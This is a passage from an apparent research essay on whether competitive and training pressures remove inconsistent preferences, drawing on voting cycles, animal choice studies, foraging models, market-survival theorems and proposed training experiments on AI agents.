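| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Each director's preferences are transitive. But Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose X over Y, Bob and Carol outvote Alice to choose Y over Z, and Carol and Alice outvote Bob to choose Z over X. If the board has adopted Y, a consultant could charge it a fee to switch to X, another to switch to Z, and a third to switch back to Y. A majority supports every switch, and all three directors end up worse off.

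Bales suggests that boards keep majority voting because cycles cause little trouble in practice or because its benefits outweigh them. Both explanations are plausible. If three directors ranked three proposals at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (about 6%) would produce a cycle. A board can also refuse to reopen a question it has settled, which stops the consultant without changing anyone's preferences. Letting one director decide everything would eliminate the cycles, but the board would lose the other directors' judgment.

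Democracies can have cyclic preferences too, if successive governments prefer X to Y, then Y to Z, then Z to X. Bales calls these arguments "handwavey", and he has no data on how often such cycles happen or how much harm they do. The examples suggest that the pressure on boards and governments to remove cycles is weak, or that something outweighs it. A more capable agent might still face strong pressure, or might be able to remove its cycles without losing the benefits of majority voting.

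### Consistency in animals

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) collected people's judgments of how smart and how coherent various animals, humans, organizations and machine learning models are. Entities judged smarter tended to be judged less coherent. These judgments are impressions rather than counts of axiom violations, and a simple animal may look coherent because it does so few things.

Bales mentions evidence that many animals come closer than people to satisfying the axioms. One possible reason is that a more intelligent agent makes finer distinctions, which gives it more opportunities to be inconsistent. An agent that distinguishes 10 options has 120 sets of three in which its preferences could form a cycle, while a smarter agent that distinguishes 100 has 161,700. If the first agent has cycles in 5% of its sets, it has six cycles. If the smarter agent has them in only 1%, it has more than 1,600.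 Whether intelligence makes an agent more or less consistent can therefore depend on whether we measure the number of cycles or their rate.

Male fruit flies choose mates fairly consistently. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) let males choose between females from two inbred lines at a time, testing all 45 pairs of ten lines. They report that the males' preferences were transitive in 95% of the sets of three lines. They found the same percentage when they repeated the experiment, and 99% with males of another strain. When one fertile but unattractive line was excluded, males tended to mate with the females that produced the most offspring.

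This is what we would expect if natural selection favors consistent preferences, but it isn't strong evidence of pressure against cycles. If flies' choices mostly depend on a single quantity, such as how readily a female mates, the choices will be transitive without any such pressure. When Arbuthnott and colleagues corrected for female receptivity, the share of transitive sets fell to 88%, and the correlation with offspring disappeared. They also tested each male only once, so they measured the consistency of a population, not of individual flies.

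Worms can be much less consistent. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, worms chose one odor about twice as often as another when the third option was a neutral liquid. When a third odor replaced the liquid, the ratio reversed, although only about 10% of the worms chose the new odor. No fixed ranking of the odors explains this. But natural selection would only weakly favor removing the flaw if worms rarely encounter that combination of odors, or lose little when they do.

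Some apparent violations have a simpler explanation. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) tested whether an inferior third option would change starlings' preference between a larger meal after a longer delay and a smaller meal after a shorter one. Animals have to learn about the options by trying them, so changing the third option also changes how much they eat.

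In a group of six birds whose total food varied in this way, the preference for the larger meal tended to be stronger when the third option had left them hungrier (p = 0.06). When the researchers gave another six birds extra food to even out the difference, the effect disappeared. Extra food also changed the birds' choices when there was no third option. Six birds are too few to rule out a small effect of the third option itself, but hunger seems to explain most of the change in preference.

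A choice can also be wasteful in the laboratory but sensible in the wild. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, starlings give up food for early information about whether a meal is coming. The information is useless in the experiment, but a wild bird could use it to leave and look elsewhere. To tell whether selection is working against a bias, we would need to know how much the bias harms animals in the wild. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* (2025) leaves that measurement to future research.

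The forum post *Contra "Strong Coherence"* asks why, if intelligence favors coherence, humans and other animals don't behave as if they had one fixed utility function. A commenter replied that most animals are well adapted to a local environment and can't build an industrial civilization. Humans are the first species that can, and may build AI that is much more coherent than they are. If so, the inconsistency of animals is weak evidence about advanced AI. But the reply also means that evolution provides little evidence for the strong pressure toward coherence that the commenter expects.

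### A cycle that gets the most food

Natural selection can favor choices that look cyclic. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, showed that an animal may choose A over B, B over C and C over A while maximizing its long-term rate of energy gain. According to the University of Bristol's summary, *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, this can happen when the options now available indicate what will be available soon and at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle than the others.

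In a simplified example, food A provides 10 units of energy and takes five minutes to eat. B provides 5 units and C provides 4, and each takes one minute. The animal finds two foods at a time but can eat only one before the other disappears. It then looks for other food nearby. A and C appear together only in rich areas.

| Foods on offer | Other food nearby | Energy after five minutes | Better choice |
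| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 1 unit per minute | A: 10; B: 5 + 4 = 9 | A |
| B and C | 1 unit per minute | B: 5 + 4 = 9; C: 4 + 4 = 8 | B |
| A and C | 2 units per minute | A: 10; C: 4 + 8 = 12 | C |

The animal's choices form a cycle when we describe the outcomes as foods, but they maximize expected utility when we describe the outcomes as amounts of energy. This redescription has content because we can fix it in advance and use it to predict what the animal will do in new areas. A seller who wanted to exploit the cycle would have to make the surroundings look rich or poor at the right moments. Selection in this example removes behavior that wastes energy, and the apparent cycle remains because it doesn't waste any.

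Wu and Pulcu (2026), in *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, simulated selection among agents that choose between gambles and reproduce in proportion to their winnings. They began with 15 strategies, combining three attitudes to risk with five ways of treating probabilities. Four of the five ways distort the probabilities, which generally violates the independence axiom. Across 10,000 simulated environments, every strategy that distorted probabilities died out within 100 generations. This is some of the most direct evidence that competition removes exploitable preferences, but it comes from a simulation in which average winnings determine who reproduces.

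The two surviving strategies treated probabilities accurately, but one was risk-neutral and the other risk-seeking. Seeking risk is compatible with expected utility theory, but an agent that always carried out its preferences would win more on average by being neutral. The simulated agents sometimes chose the option they valued less, and the risk-seeking strategy did best when they did this often, probably because seeking risk exaggerates the differences between options and so leads to fewer serious mistakes. When Wu and Pulcu started with 1,000 random strategies instead, the winners were mostly risk-seeking. If one bias compensates for another flaw in this way, removing only the bias can make an agent worse off.

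### Which traders survive

Economists have a more precise version of the idea that competition eliminates irrational agents. In a complete market, people can trade claims on every possible future event. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that in such a market, a trader's long-run survival depends only on their beliefs and how much they value the future relative to the present. Other things being equal, the market favors traders who learn by Bayes' rule and whose initial beliefs don't exclude the truth.

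For example, suppose two equally patient traders bet on a fair coin, and each divides their wealth between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities they assign. One trader correctly believes that the chance of heads is 0.5, and the other believes it is 0.6. After one head and one tail, the mistaken trader's wealth relative to the other's has changed by a factor of

(0.6/0.5) × (0.4/0.5) = 0.96

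After 100 tosses with 50 heads, it is down to about 13% of its original level.

The mistaken trader's probabilities add up to 1, so nobody can make a Dutch book against the trader, who maximizes expected utility throughout. Competition ruins the trader because they are wrong about the coin. This supports Bales's point that satisfying the axioms provides limited protection. The theorem compares expected utility maximizers with each other, so it isn't evidence that markets eliminate cyclic preferences or preferential gaps.

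Greater patience can outweigh a mistaken belief. Suppose the mistaken trader values consumption in the next period at 0.98 of consumption in this one, and the trader with the correct belief values it at 0.95. The mistaken trader saves more, so their wealth relative to the other trader's now changes by a factor of 0.96 × (0.98/0.95)² ≈ 1.02 after one head and one tail. In the long run, the share of wealth held by the trader with the correct belief shrinks toward zero.

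Blume and Easley found that these conclusions may not hold in incomplete markets, where other features of traders' preferences can affect who survives. They later showed that even in complete markets, the earlier conditions for survival were necessary but not sufficient.

### Measuring the pressure

*Contra "Strong Coherence"* calls for research on which environments and training objectives select for coherence, and how strongly. The trends in language models don't answer this question, because it is unclear what causes them. Researchers would first need to estimate how much a given violation of coherence hurts performance during training.

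Suppose a flaw lowers an agent's score by 3 points in one of every 10,000 training episodes, and its scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 10. The flaw lowers the agent's average score by 0.0003 points, so a process that selects agents only by average score would need more than four billion episodes to detect it reliably. A process that compares results only in the situations where the flaw appears would need about 44 such episodes, or 440,000 in total. How quickly training removes a flaw can therefore depend as much on how well it links losses to particular choices as on how large the losses are. The prediction that reinforcement learning will "crush out" circular preferences assumes that these preferences lower scores enough for the learning method to detect.

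Researchers could also train copies of an agent that starts with a known cycle, changing only what the cycle costs:

| Offers during training | Prediction if losses remove the cycle |
| --- | --- |
| Swaps around the cycle, with a fee for each | The cycle shrinks, and shrinks faster when the fees are larger or the offers more frequent |
| The same swaps, with no fees | The cycle remains |
| No swaps around the cycle | The cycle remains |

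If the cycle shrank equally in all three groups, the losses would not explain why it shrank. Another group could start with a preferential gap and follow DSM, so that the gap causes no losses. The pressure claim gives no reason to expect this gap to close. If it closed anyway, training would favor complete preferences for some other reason, perhaps a gain like the one in Wentworth and Lorell's contract argument.

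After training, testers should offer the agent each swap separately and then the whole series, using both familiar and unfamiliar goods. The agent might still choose A over B, B over C, and C over A when the swaps are offered separately, but refuse the swap that would complete a losing series. In that case, training would have taught the agent to avoid the loss without removing the preferences that made it possible.
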